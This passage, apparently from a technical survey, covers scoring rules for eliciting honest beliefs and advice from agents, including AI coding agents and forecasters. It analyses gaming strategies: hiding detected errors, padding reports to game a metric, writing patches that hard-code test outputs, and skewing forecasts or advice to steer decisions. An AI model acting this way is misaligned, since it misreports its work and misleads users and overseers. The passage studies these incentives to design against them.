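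The theory excludes this case by assuming the two texts are independent once the item is fixed, so they can resemble each other only because of the item. Texts from the same model, or from models with similar training data, break that assumption. The GEM researchers warn that their method might unfairly rank GPT-4o first if every reference came from GPT-4o, so they say the references must contain original human information.

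Reporting an insight that nobody else has adds almost nothing to the score. A reviewer who finds an error that 90% of other reviewers would miss may score better by hiding it, just as when the score depends on an instructor who is likely to miss a subtle error in a proof. Suppose the evaluator gives the reference review an 85% chance of calling the proof correct after a favourable review and 40% after a critical one. The expected log scores are then −0.34 for praising the proof and −0.88 for reporting the error. A perfect evaluator would account for the fact that other reviewers usually miss such errors and still forecast 90% after the critical review. Reporting the error would then score −0.33, barely better than praising the proof.

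A writer can also score higher by learning more about the item and reporting details that are useful to no one. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that an agent could fill a report with details specific to the source, which would help the critic match it with other reports, but they didn't test this attack. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule it out, because the extra details are real information about the source. The statement-level metric gives no credit for details missing from the references, but it doesn't penalize false details, and neither does a fixed list of questions.

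## What an action reveals about the agent's beliefs

A coding agent can submit a patch (a change to a program's code) or stop and ask for help. Neither action states a probability, but the choice depends on how likely the agent thinks the patch is to work. The choice therefore reveals something about the agent's credence, and a general result from decision theory shows how much.

Let R(a, x) be any reward that depends on an action a and an outcome x. For each belief P, let a_P be an action with the highest expected reward under P, with ties broken in any way. Now score a reported belief by the reward of the action that is best for it:

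S(P, x) = R(a_P, x).

Suppose the agent believes Q but reports P. The report leads to the action a_P, which can't have a higher expected reward under Q than a_Q, because a_Q is by definition the best action for Q. So S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), and the rule is proper. It is like giving your opinion to an assistant who will do whatever is best for you if that opinion is right. Misstating your opinion can't lead the assistant to an action you expect to be better than the one it would have taken if you had been truthful.

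Dawid and Musio (2014) give this proof in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. Grünwald and Dawid had described the construction ten years earlier in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. Conversely, every proper scoring rule gives the payoffs of the best action in some decision task, as *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) points out.

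The construction can make an improper rule proper. Absolute error is improper because a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 minimizes expected loss by reporting 1. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that scoring each credence by the loss of the report that is best under it turns absolute error into the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper.

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its action requires that a best action exist. One always exists when the list of actions is finite, but may not otherwise. For example, suppose a forecaster states a mean and a variance, and the loss is the squared error divided by the stated variance. Stating a larger variance always lowers the expected loss, so there is no best report unless the variance has an upper limit.

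### Submitting a patch

Suppose a coding agent has written a patch and must decide whether to submit it or ask for help. Submitting earns 1 point if the patch is correct and loses 3 if it is wrong, while asking for help earns 0. This is the threshold scheme for abstaining from a question, applied to a patch instead of an answer. If the agent believes the patch is correct with probability p, submitting has an expected reward of 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

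The induced scoring rule gives every credence below 0.75 a score of 0. Every credence above 0.75 scores 1 if the patch is correct and −3 if it is wrong. Agents with credences of 0.76 and 0.999 both submit and get the same score, so the rule is not strictly proper. Someone who sees an agent submit learns only that its credence is above 0.75.

If a wrong patch carries no penalty, submitting has an expected reward of p, the probability that the patch passes, which is never below the 0 for asking for help. The agent therefore submits however confident it is, and the submission reveals nothing about its confidence. This happens when a patch earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and an agent in doubt has no better option.

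Adding actions makes the agent's choice more informative and changes what the existing actions reveal. Suppose the agent can also submit the patch as a draft for review, which earns 0.5 if the patch is correct and loses 0.5 if it is wrong. Asking for help is now best below a credence of 0.5, a draft is best between 0.5 and about 0.83, and submitting outright is best above that. Submitting outright now reveals a credence above about 0.83 instead of 0.75, even though its reward hasn't changed.

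An observer can partly check this interpretation against the results. If the agent is calibrated and cares only about the reward, more than 75% of the patches it submits in the original task should be correct. A lower rate means that the agent is overconfident or that something else makes submitting attractive, but the rate alone doesn't show which.

### Recovering the exact credence from bets

Healy presents Savage's theory as a choice from a menu of bets. If the menu offers $100 if an event happens or $100 if it doesn't, the agent's choice shows whether its credence in the event is above or below 0.5. Adding a sure $75 to the menu divides the possible credences into three ranges, with boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75. As the menu grows, the ranges shrink, and in the limit the choice reveals the exact credence.

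The developer could offer a separate bet on the patch at every threshold t between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The bet at threshold t yields y − t, so an agent that accepts it gains 1 − t if the patch is correct and loses t if it is wrong. An agent with credence q expects to gain q − t, so it should accept every bet with t below q and refuse the rest. The original task is the bet at t = 0.75 with its payoffs multiplied by four.

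If the agent accepts every bet up to r, its total payoff is

∫₀ʳ (y − t) dt = ry − r²/2.

Because y² = y, this payoff is half the RLCR reward, y − (r − y)², so only r = q maximizes its expected value. The bets are equivalent to the quiz with randomly drawn penalties. The table shows the payoffs for an agent with a credence of 0.7.

| Accepts bets up to | Payoff if the patch is correct | Payoff if the patch is wrong | Expected payoff |
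|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.225 |
| 0.7 | 0.455 | −0.245 | 0.245 |
| 0.8 | 0.480 | −0.320 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.495 | −0.405 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.200 |

The bets elicit the credence exactly as the Brier score does, and they show why that score penalizes small errors so lightly. An agent with a credence of 0.7 that accepts bets up to 0.8 takes unfavourable bets over a range of 0.1. The expected loss on these bets averages 0.05, so the total expected loss is 0.005.

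If the bet at threshold t has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) instead, the expected loss from a misreport is the same as under the log score. If the weighting leaves a gap, for example by including no bets between 0.4 and 0.6, the rule can't distinguish between credences in that range.

The developer can avoid settling infinitely many bets by asking the agent for the highest threshold it would accept, drawing a threshold at random, and settling only the bet at that threshold. Experimental economists use a similar method called a multiple price list. In Healy's version, each of 100 rows offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, from 1% to 100%, and the experimenter pays out one random row. The list's expected score is the payoff from the threshold bets plus a constant of one half. A person who misreports gets the option they like less on some rows, which is easier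 to see than which report maximizes a quadratic formula.

Both methods recover the agent's exact credence by having the agent state a number, but a single ordinary action, such as submitting the patch, shows only whether its credence is above or below a threshold.

### Which facts about a belief an action can reveal

Often a developer needs only a summary of a belief. Property elicitation is the study of which summaries a scoring rule can elicit. Frongillo and Kash trace it to Savage's work on eliciting expected values, and credit the general question to Osband in 1985 and to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008.

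Some actions reveal one number exactly and nothing else. Suppose an agent reserves time on a server before running a job. It loses 1 point for each reserved minute it doesn't use and 3 points for each minute the job runs over. Reserving one more minute loses 1 point if the job will already have finished and avoids losing 3 if it won't. The agent should therefore reserve just enough time that it thinks the job has a 75% chance of finishing. An agent that expects a predictable run time and one that sees a small chance of a ten-hour delay may reserve the same amount of time.

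Scoring rules cannot elicit every summary of a forecaster's beliefs. Frongillo and Kash prove that none elicits the shortest interval that contains a given share of the forecaster's probability.

When an agent chooses from a list of actions, no reward can make it pick one action when it is sure either way and another when it is in doubt. The difference in expected reward between two actions is linear in the agent's credence, so an action that is better at both 0.1 and 0.9 is also better at every credence in between. The developer would need separate actions for being sure that the patch works and being sure that it doesn't.

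With more than two outcomes, the beliefs that share a best action form a region with flat sides. Lambert and Shoham showed in 2009 that these regions make up a power diagram, which assigns each point to the centre with the smallest squared distance after an adjustment for each centre. If a bug has three possible causes, the possible beliefs about the cause form a triangle, which is divided into polygons of beliefs that share the same best repair.

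### Reading an action as a claim

People who receive a patch usually take it as an implied claim that it meets the specification, rather than as evidence about a threshold. If the patch fails, they may feel misled by the agent, even though it never said the patch would work.

Whether the submission was honest depends on the convention that links actions to beliefs. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) write in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that a scoring rule gives actions a "meaning" by determining the beliefs for which each action is optimal. If experimenters use one rule to pay people and another to judge their choices, they will misinterpret those choices. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a penalty of 3 for a wrong patch, and a user assumes that submitted patches are at least 95% likely to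 work. An agent that submits a patch it believes is 80% likely to work follows the convention it was trained on but misleads the user.

The developer sets the agent's threshold for submitting a patch by choosing the reward, often without intending to. It is better to base the reward on how much a wrong patch would harm the user and how much a correct one would help. If the harm is nine times the benefit, a penalty of 9 for a wrong patch and a reward of 1 for a correct one make the agent submit only when the user can expect to gain. Users with a different ratio of harm to benefit need a different penalty, or an agent that can adjust its threshold when they state their ratio. The developer should also tell users the threshold, since they can't see it in the patch.

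The agent also has to know the convention. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI assistance. Only 10 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision. Without that information, participants have to guess what the experimenter wants, and a choice that looks like bad judgment may be a good answer to the problem they thought they had been given. An agent told only to "fix the bug" also has to guess how bad a wrong patch would be.

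A developer can't learn an agent's credence just by assigning a probability to each action. Suppose the developer treats a submission as a report of 0.95 and a request for help as a report of 0.25, and scores both with the Brier loss. The agent then submits whenever its credence is above 0.6, the midpoint of the two values. A submission therefore reveals only that the agent's credence is above 0.6, which may be far below the assigned 0.95.

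### When tests stand in for correctness

The implied claim also depends on what the developer checks. If the reward depends on a set of tests, the best action depends on the probability that the patch passes those tests, so the claim narrows from "this patch meets the specification" to "this patch passes these tests".

Suppose the tests pass every correct patch but also 60% of the wrong ones. If an agent has credence p that its patch is correct, it expects the patch to pass with probability p + 0.6(1 − p). With a penalty of 3 for failing, the agent submits when this probability is above 0.75, or equivalently when p is above 0.375. The agent may therefore submit a patch that it thinks is probably wrong. If the tests are instead too strict, rejecting 20% of correct patches and every wrong one, the probability of passing is 0.8p, and the agent submits only when p is above about 0.94.

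| Penalty for a failed patch | Submits above this credence: label is correctness | Tests pass 60% of wrong patches | Tests reject 20% of correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always submits | Always submits | Always submits |
| 1 | 0.50 | Always submits | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Never submits |

A developer who knew the error rates could raise the penalty to compensate. With the lenient tests, a penalty of 9 restores the intended threshold of 0.75. But these rates hold only for patches that the agent didn't write with the tests in mind. An agent that can see the test inputs could write a patch that returns the expected output for each of them and does nothing else. It might give that patch a 99% chance of passing and no chance of being correct. Submitting it would reveal only the agent's high credence that the patch will pass. Hidden tests that cover more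 of the specification make such a patch less likely to pass.

Some implied claims are never tested. A user may assume that a patch opens no security hole and doesn't slow the program down. If the reward never depends on these properties, the agent's submission carries no information about them, except where they correlate with passing the tests. The specification may also be ambiguous. "Sort the customers by name" doesn't specify where accented letters go, so "meets the specification" is not yet an event that can have a probability. The agent can only forecast which reading the reviewer will adopt.

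### Beliefs, preferences and outside stakes

All these thresholds rest on the assumption that the agent wants only the stated reward. Economists who infer beliefs from choices have long known that this is a strong assumption. Manski (2004) notes in *Measuring Expectations* that many combinations of preferences and expectations can fit the same observed choices, and recommends asking people for their probabilities. An agent that submits a patch may be 90% sure it is correct and act on the stated penalty of 3, or it may be only 60% sure and act as if the penalty were 1.

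A benefit from the action itself lowers the credence threshold for taking it. If the agent also gains 1 point for closing a task, whether or not the patch works, it submits when 4p − 3 + 1 is positive, which means when its credence p is above 0.5. If the benefit is 3 points, it submits at any credence above 0. A dislike of asking for help also lowers the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that language models act on preferences of their own. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to use these instead of the preferences the user specified. It also cites a finding by Pal and colleagues that well-calibrated statements of uncertainty don't necessarily lead to consistent actions. Its own experiments specify the costs and use tasks with known correct probabilities, to separate mistaken beliefs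 from unexpected preferences.

Agents may also choose partly at random. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether models' stated beliefs fit their decisions without requiring the models to maximize expected reward exactly. For example, it allows for an agent that chooses better actions more often but not always, with odds that rise exponentially with the difference in expected reward. In the patch task, with the simplest scaling, such an agent submits 65% of the time at a credence of 0.9 and 35% of the time at 0.6. One submission is therefore little evidence of the agent's credence, but someone who knew the scaling could infer it from the submission rate over many similar patches.

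*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) estimates an agent's beliefs in a similar way, from how often it picks each component when it proposes experiments. The paper acknowledges that its smoothing can obscure the signal when there are many options, and that it misses beliefs about combinations because it treats components separately. These frequencies can also mislead because an agent may try a component to learn about it, without expecting it to work. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests a useful standard for all such estimates: the attributed beliefs should predict what the model does in new circumstances. For instance, a credence inferred from patches with a penalty of 3 should predict which patches the agent submits when the penalty is 9.

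A stake in the outcome is harder to detect than a benefit from the action. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) analyses such stakes. They don't distort the report if the expert's utility is linear in money, because the stake adds the same amount to the expected value of every report. If utility is curved, however, the elicited probability can differ from the expert's true one under all three procedures studied: scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes.

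Suppose an engineer will be worth $200,000 if a product works and $100,000 if it fails, and values an extra dollar half as much in the first case. Her credence that it works is 0.7. A small bet at threshold t has a positive expected value to her only if

0.7 × (1 − t) × ½ > 0.3 × t,

which holds for t below about 0.54. An observer who saw her refuse every bet above that would conclude that she thought the product little better than an even chance. Making the bets smaller doesn't help. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had argued that small payoffs make the curvature of utility negligible, but Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the rest of the expert's fortune must also be independent of the event.

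An agent that maximizes the sum of its expected rewards has linear utility, so this distortion doesn't arise for it. But a trained agent may be cautious in ways that its reward doesn't require. *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, covers agents that hold a range of probabilities and judge each option by the worst one in the range. Suppose such an agent thinks the chance of a correct patch is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. It accepts the threshold bets only up to 0.3, but under the Brier loss it reports 0.5, which guarantees the same loss whether or not the patch is correct. Apart from scale, the two rewards differ only by an amount that depends only on whether the patch is correct, so an agent with a single credence would report that credence under both.

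Offering each bet in both directions exposes some of these problems. An agent with a credence of 0.7 that gains an extra 0.1 from every bet it accepts will bet on the patch up to a threshold of 0.8 and against it down to 0.6. An observer can infer the extra benefit from this overlap and the credence from its midpoint. But the engineer's bets in the two directions meet exactly at 0.54, as they would for someone with a credence of 0.54 and no stake in the product, so an observer has to learn about the stake from another source to correct for it.

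## Predictions and advice that change the outcome

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that honesty is optimal when the report affects the outcome used to score it. A forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a published prediction of a bank run can help to cause one. Similarly, if a company launches a product because an adviser predicted success, the adviser is later scored on a launch that the advice caused.

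### Advice that selects the action

Suppose a principal is choosing between options A and B and asks an expert how likely each is to succeed. The expert believes A has a 0.6 chance and B a 0.05 chance. The principal's decision rule, the procedure for choosing an action based on the report, is to take the option with the higher reported chance. Nobody learns how the other option would have turned out, so only the forecast for the chosen option is scored.

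If the expert reports honestly, the principal chooses A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert instead reports 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, the principal chooses B, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The expert thus cuts the loss by four fifths by steering the principal towards an option that almost always fails. The expert's record would also look excellent, because the forecast for B is honest and the false forecast for A is never tested.

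Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule is strictly proper when the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same report always leads to the same action. In the example, if an expert reports 0.5 for B instead of 0.05, the principal still chooses A, so the false number affects neither the choice nor the score. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) therefore also uses a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness, which requires a strict incentive for honesty only about actions that the principal might take.

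Othman and Sandholm found a rule that meets this standard when the principal always takes the option the expert reports as better. If r is the reported chance of success for the chosen option, the expert earns 2r − r² if it succeeds and −r² if it fails. This is the RLCR reward, so an honest expert again expects p², where p is the option's chance of success. The expert therefore gains by getting the best option chosen, since p² increases with p.

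Chen and Kash extend the rule to a principal who assigns a utility u (zero or more) to each of several outcomes and takes the option with the highest expected utility U. The score is then 2U × u − U², where U is calculated from the report and u is the utility of the actual outcome. Because the score depends on the report only through U, an expert who describes a gamble between 0 and 100 as a sure 50 gets the same expected score as an honest one. Rewarding accuracy about the spread too would bring back the original problem, because certain outcomes are easier to forecast.

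### Trying every option some of the time

To get honest forecasts for every option, the principal can choose at random, with a positive probability for each, and divide the score by the probability of the option that was chosen. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, give this simple version of Chen and Kash's more general formula. If the principal takes option i with probability D_i and its forecast has expected score S_i, the overall expected score is

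Σ D_i × (S_i / D_i) = Σ S_i.

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by changing them. The table compares three reports by an expert with credences of 0.6 and 0.05. In the last column, the principal has a 99% chance of taking the option reported as better and a 1% chance of taking the other option.

| Report for A and B | Option reported as better | Expected Brier loss, chosen option only | Expected score, Othman and Sandholm's rule | Expected Brier loss divided by choice probability |
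|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.05 (honest) | A | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 and 0.05 | B | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | A | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Only the last column penalizes the false forecast for B in the third row.

The drawback is that the principal must actually choose B 1% of the time, even after hearing that it will almost certainly fail. This lowers the average success rate only from 0.6 to 0.5945, but the principal may be unwilling or forbidden to choose B if it is a dangerous dose of a drug. If the principal would back out when B comes up, the rule is deterministic in practice, and an expert who expects this can go back to steering the principal's choice.

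The score for B is also multiplied by 100. If B succeeds, an expert who honestly gave it a probability of 0.05 has a loss of about 90. The standard deviation of the honest expert's loss is 2.0, compared with 0.22 if the principal could always see both outcomes, so estimating the expert's average score with the same precision takes more than 80 times as many decisions. Trying B less often increases that number further. If payments have an upper limit, the principal must scale down every payment so that the rare large ones fit under the limit, which weakens the incentive on every ordinary decision.

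Chen and Kash also give a rule that avoids large multipliers by having the principal experiment more. The principal takes each option with probability proportional to its reported chance of success, which here means taking B about 8% of the time. With reports r_j for the options, the expert scores 2Σr_j − Σr_j² for a success and −Σr_j² for a failure, so with two options the score never exceeds 2. The rule is strictly proper, but the principal's success rate falls to about 0.56.

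### Several advisers

Consulting several experts brings new problems. In a decision market, experts revise a shared forecast one after another, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. Othman and Sandholm showed that such a market cannot guarantee honesty if the principal chooses the option with the highest final forecast.

For example, suppose the current forecasts are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and the last expert agrees about A but knows that B's chance is 0.5. If the expert corrects B to 0.5, the principal still takes A, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for A has not improved. If the expert raises B to 0.61 instead, the principal takes B. The expert is then rewarded for making the decision worse, because 0.61 is closer than 0.3 to the true 0.5, which lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.028. Othman and Sandholm's single-expert rule does not prevent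 this, because the improvement for B under that rule is also 0.028.

Wang and Pfeiffer simulated such a market with learning agents. The principal wanted to pick an urn of the red type, and each agent saw some balls drawn from the urns before revising the forecast. When the principal chose at random and divided the scores by the choice probabilities, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and the system learned as efficiently as a single agent with all the information. When the principal always picked the urn reported as better, the agents manipulated their reports, but the decisions were often still good.

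Another approach is to make the advisers' rewards add up to zero. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) attributes this method, called joint scoring, to Hudson (2024) and says that under certain conditions it removes the incentive to steer the principal towards predictable actions. Suppose two experts share the same beliefs about A and B, and each earns the other's Brier loss minus their own. If one gets the principal to switch from A to B, both losses fall from 0.24 to 0.0475 and the difference stays at zero. This simple version depends on the experts having the same information. An expert who knew more than the rival about B alone would still gain from getting B chosen, as in the market example. Della Penna also lists coalitions, the need for simultaneous reports and experts' willingness to take part as possible difficulties.

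### Experts who care about the decision

The rules so far assume that an expert cares about the decision only because it affects their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops this assumption but makes the problem easier in another way, because the principal sees the outcome whatever they decide. In the paper's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the weekend before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback if the mayor chooses the hall.

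Suppose the mayor books the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 0.4, and the kickback is worth 0.1 points to the forecaster. If the forecaster's credence is 0.3, an honest report leads the mayor to choose the park and gives the forecaster an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Reporting slightly over 0.4 raises the expected loss to about 0.22 but earns the kickback, for a net loss of about 0.12.

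Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, under which the mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus the forecaster's own benefit from the decision. Here she can subtract 0.1 from the score when she books the hall, or add 0.1 when she chooses the park. The two versions give the same incentives because they differ by a constant, but the forecaster may refuse to take part under the first, which pays less. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as they can check her decision afterwards.

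The mayor has to know the size of the kickback. If she underestimates it by δ, the forecaster gains by misreporting only when their credence is less than √δ below the threshold. With δ = 0.01, this range is 0.3 to 0.4. Multiplying the score by four halves its width. Near the threshold, the park and the hall are almost equally good for the mayor, so the remaining misreports do her little harm. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and shows that the score needs to penalize misreports strongly only near the principal's thresholds.

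### Predictions that alter the event

A forecast can also change the event it predicts without anyone using it to choose between options. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this case, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. Let f(r) be the probability that the expert gives to the event once the expert's report r is public. A report is a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning it matches what the expert believes after making it. The paper uses this as its standard of honesty.

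A fixed point always exists if f is continuous, but there may be several. In their example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a report of r is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

so reports of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. Under the Brier loss, 10% and 90% have the same expected loss of 0.09. But reporting 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest possible. A system that minimized its expected loss would therefore announce a certain bank run, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and much less harmful.

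If f is discontinuous, it may have no fixed point. Suppose a dam has an 80% chance of failing, repairs would reduce that to 1%, and engineers will make the repairs only if the reported chance is above 50%. No single number the expert reports can then be accurate. The expert can only give two conditional forecasts, 80% without repairs and 1% with them, which brings back the problem of scoring a forecast for an option that nobody takes.

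### Why the best report is usually inaccurate

A forecast's influence on the outcome distorts the report even when the influence is weak and there is only one fixed point. Suppose the fixed point is 0.7, meaning that the event has probability 0.7 if the forecast is 0.7, and that raising the report by one percentage point raises the event's probability by α points.

| Influence α | Report with the lowest expected Brier loss | Probability after that report | Error |
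|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.105 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Events with a probability near 0 or 1 are easier to predict, so the forecaster gains by pushing the probability towards an extreme. When the exaggeration is small, the gain in predictability is proportional to its size, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows only with its square. Some exaggeration therefore always raises the expected score here, unless the forecaster has no influence or the fixed point is at 0.5, where the expected score for an honest report has zero slope.

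Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this weakness. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between the extremes, there is a weak form of influence under which the fixed point is unique but another report is better. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome zero probability.

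With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can reduce the error as far as the principal likes, provided that the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Let G(r) again be the expected score of an honest report. At the best report, if it lies between the extremes, the slope of the expected score is zero:

G″(r)(f(r) − r) + G′(r)f′(r) = 0,

so the error r − f(r) equals f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r). For the Brier score the ratio G′/G″ is r − ½, which gives the errors in the table. If G′(r) = e^{Kr}, the ratio is 1/K everywhere, and a large K makes the error small. With an influence of at most 0.3, K = 30 keeps the error at or below 0.01.

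The drawback is that the stakes vary hugely with the prediction. With K = 30, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 3.3 million times as much near 0.75 as near 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every rule with such a guarantee, the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They expect that a model trained this way might be much less accurate where the stakes are low.

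The exponential rule also makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others. It gives a higher score when the event is likely, so the bank-run forecaster would choose a report near 90%. The reversed rule, with G′(r) = −e^{−Kr}, would favour a report near 10%. The developer would have to know which outcome is better, and the forecaster would have a reason to bring that outcome about.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every form of influence of a given strength. The exponential rule works for two outcomes because its curve bends sharply relative to its slope. Reports over three outcomes form a triangle instead of a line, and no surface over the triangle can bend that sharply in every direction at once. For weak influences, the smallest error any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the strength of the influence.

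Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the Brier score, using 948 random linear functions to model how a forecast changes the outcome probabilities. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in such settings. These functions were not fitted to real forecasts, so the simulation shows how large the errors can be when a forecast has influence but doesn't measure how much influence real forecasts have.

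### Training that ignores the influence

These results concern a forecaster who accounts for the report's effect on the outcome. A training procedure can leave out this effect by holding the outcome probabilities fixed while it improves the report. For example, a developer could publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, train the model to predict that frequency, and repeat. At α = 0.3 in the earlier example, a first report of 1 leads to 0.79, then 0.727, then 0.708, approaching 0.7. This process stops only at fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent also converges to fixed points under suitable conditions.

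In the bank-run example, the process would reach 10% if the first report were 50%, but 90% if it were 70%. The first report therefore determines whether there is a run, but at least the model isn't choosing the outcome to improve its score.

The guarantee depends on the update rule, as it did for the *SanSi* reward. If each sampled forecast is published and its eventual score is used as the reward in reinforcement learning, forecasts that make the event predictable get higher rewards, and training can reinforce them even if the scoring rule is the same. Others have proposed avoiding influence altogether by having the model predict what would happen in a world that its prediction can't affect.

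### Audits of the original probability

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) defines honesty differently, as reporting p, the probability the event had before anyone made a forecast. An auditor may discover a misreport and impose a penalty c, and discovery is more likely the further the report is from p.

Audits bring the best report closer to p, but no strictly proper rule with a finite audit penalty makes p itself the best report, except when p is 0.5. Near the truth, the expected penalty grows with the square of the misreport, so a small exaggeration still raises the expected score by more than the expected penalty. In the example with p = 0.7 and an influence of 0.3, if the probability of discovery equals the squared misreport, the best report is 0.85 without audits, 0.743 with a penalty of 1 and 0.706 with a penalty of 10.

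Chan proposes replacing the scoring rule with a fixed salary. The audit is then the only part of the reward that depends on the report, so reporting p is optimal. This requires an auditor who can tell how far the report was from p, which is close to already knowing the answer. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

The probability before a forecast is published can be a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Chan considers elections in which a confident forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home. In his model, if the favourite had a 90% chance before any forecast, publishing "90%" reduces it to about 64%, whereas a forecast of about 78% is accurate once published. An auditor who enforced the original 90% would punish the forecaster for publishing 78%, although it is the only forecast that readers could rely on.

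### Paid advice in ordinary language

Della Penna's July 2026 preprint applies these conditions to advice that may combine a plan, forecasts, caveats and a recommendation in one text. In its main example, a company wants to migrate a production system and asks several providers for proposals. A single language model could read the proposals, choose a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and set the payment. The chosen provider's text might then influence how the model judges that provider's work.

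Settlement factorization separates the choice of provider from the label that determines the provider's payment. All the proposals may influence the choice, but once it is made, the label must come from evidence other than the provider's own report, such as hidden tests or a later audit. If the report still influences the label, Della Penna measures this influence as leakage ε, the largest total-variation distance between the label's actual distribution and its distribution under the intended procedure. If scores range over an interval of length L, leakage can reduce the advantage of honesty by at most 2Lε. Half of this bound comes from changing the label and half from pandering to an evaluator's existing bias.

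Honesty therefore remains optimal if

m > D + 2Lε,

where m is the smallest expected score advantage of honest advice over any misreport and D is the most the adviser can gain from steering the decision. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, m is 0.15 and D is 0.03. A leakage of 0.05 is acceptable, because 0.13 is below 0.15, but a leakage of 0.1 is not. Multiplying all payments by ten would make D less important, but it would not reduce the effect of leakage, which grows with the payments. Replacing the leaky label with a clean one in a random 40% of cases would bring the example back to the threshold, as long as the adviser can't predict or influence which cases those are.

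Paying every adviser according to the shared decision also gives each of them little incentive to be honest, because one adviser rarely changes the decision. Suppose 21 advisers each observe the same yes/no fact with 70% accuracy, and the decision follows the majority. One adviser's vote changes the majority only about 3% of the time, so with payments between 0 and 1, honesty raises an adviser's expected payment by at most about 0.03. Paying each adviser for matching the majority of the other 20 increases that gain to about 0.37. This is a form of peer prediction, so it can also reward errors that the advisers share.

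The preprint assumes an agreed procedure for turning each text into an official record, and a known truthful record for everything the adviser might have observed. Both conditions are difficult to meet, and ordinary prose lacks the second, which is a map from beliefs to truthful reports. For ordinary scoring rules, the preprint also assumes action-neutrality, meaning that the report can't change the probabilities of the label's possible values. Della Penna acknowledges that this assumption fails when the principal always follows the advice and sees only the chosen action's outcome, and points to randomizing, compensating or joint scoring as remedies.

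Under action-neutrality, the preprint offers a decision-value score for recommendations. The adviser's score is v(a, Y), the value to the principal of the recommended action a given the observed facts Y, whether or not the principal takes it. The adviser therefore maximizes their expected score by recommending the action with the highest expected value. This is a score induced by a decision, with the adviser naming the action directly. The mayor could use it, because once she knows whether it rained, she can value both the park and the hall. The principal choosing between A and B could not, because if B is taken, nobody learns whether A would have succeeded.

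If the principal always follows the recommendation, though, the adviser can receive a share of the result. Recommending A then earns 0.6 on average and recommending B earns 0.05, so honest advice is optimal even though action-neutrality fails. Action-neutrality is therefore sufficient for honest recommendations but not necessary.

Both payments reward only the choice of action. If two advisers recommend A, the one who calls it 99% safe earns the same as the one who admits that it fails 40% of the time. Useful caveats and reasons in the text don't affect the payment unless the principal scores them separately.

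Della Penna proves these results but does not test them experimentally. The preprint proposes four experiments, including one that would gradually reveal an adviser's report to the evaluator and measure how the advantage of honest advice changes. Until someone runs them, it will remain unclear how much leakage a language-model evaluator has in practice, and whether it is small enough for the guarantee to apply.

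## Scoring an agent's account of its own work

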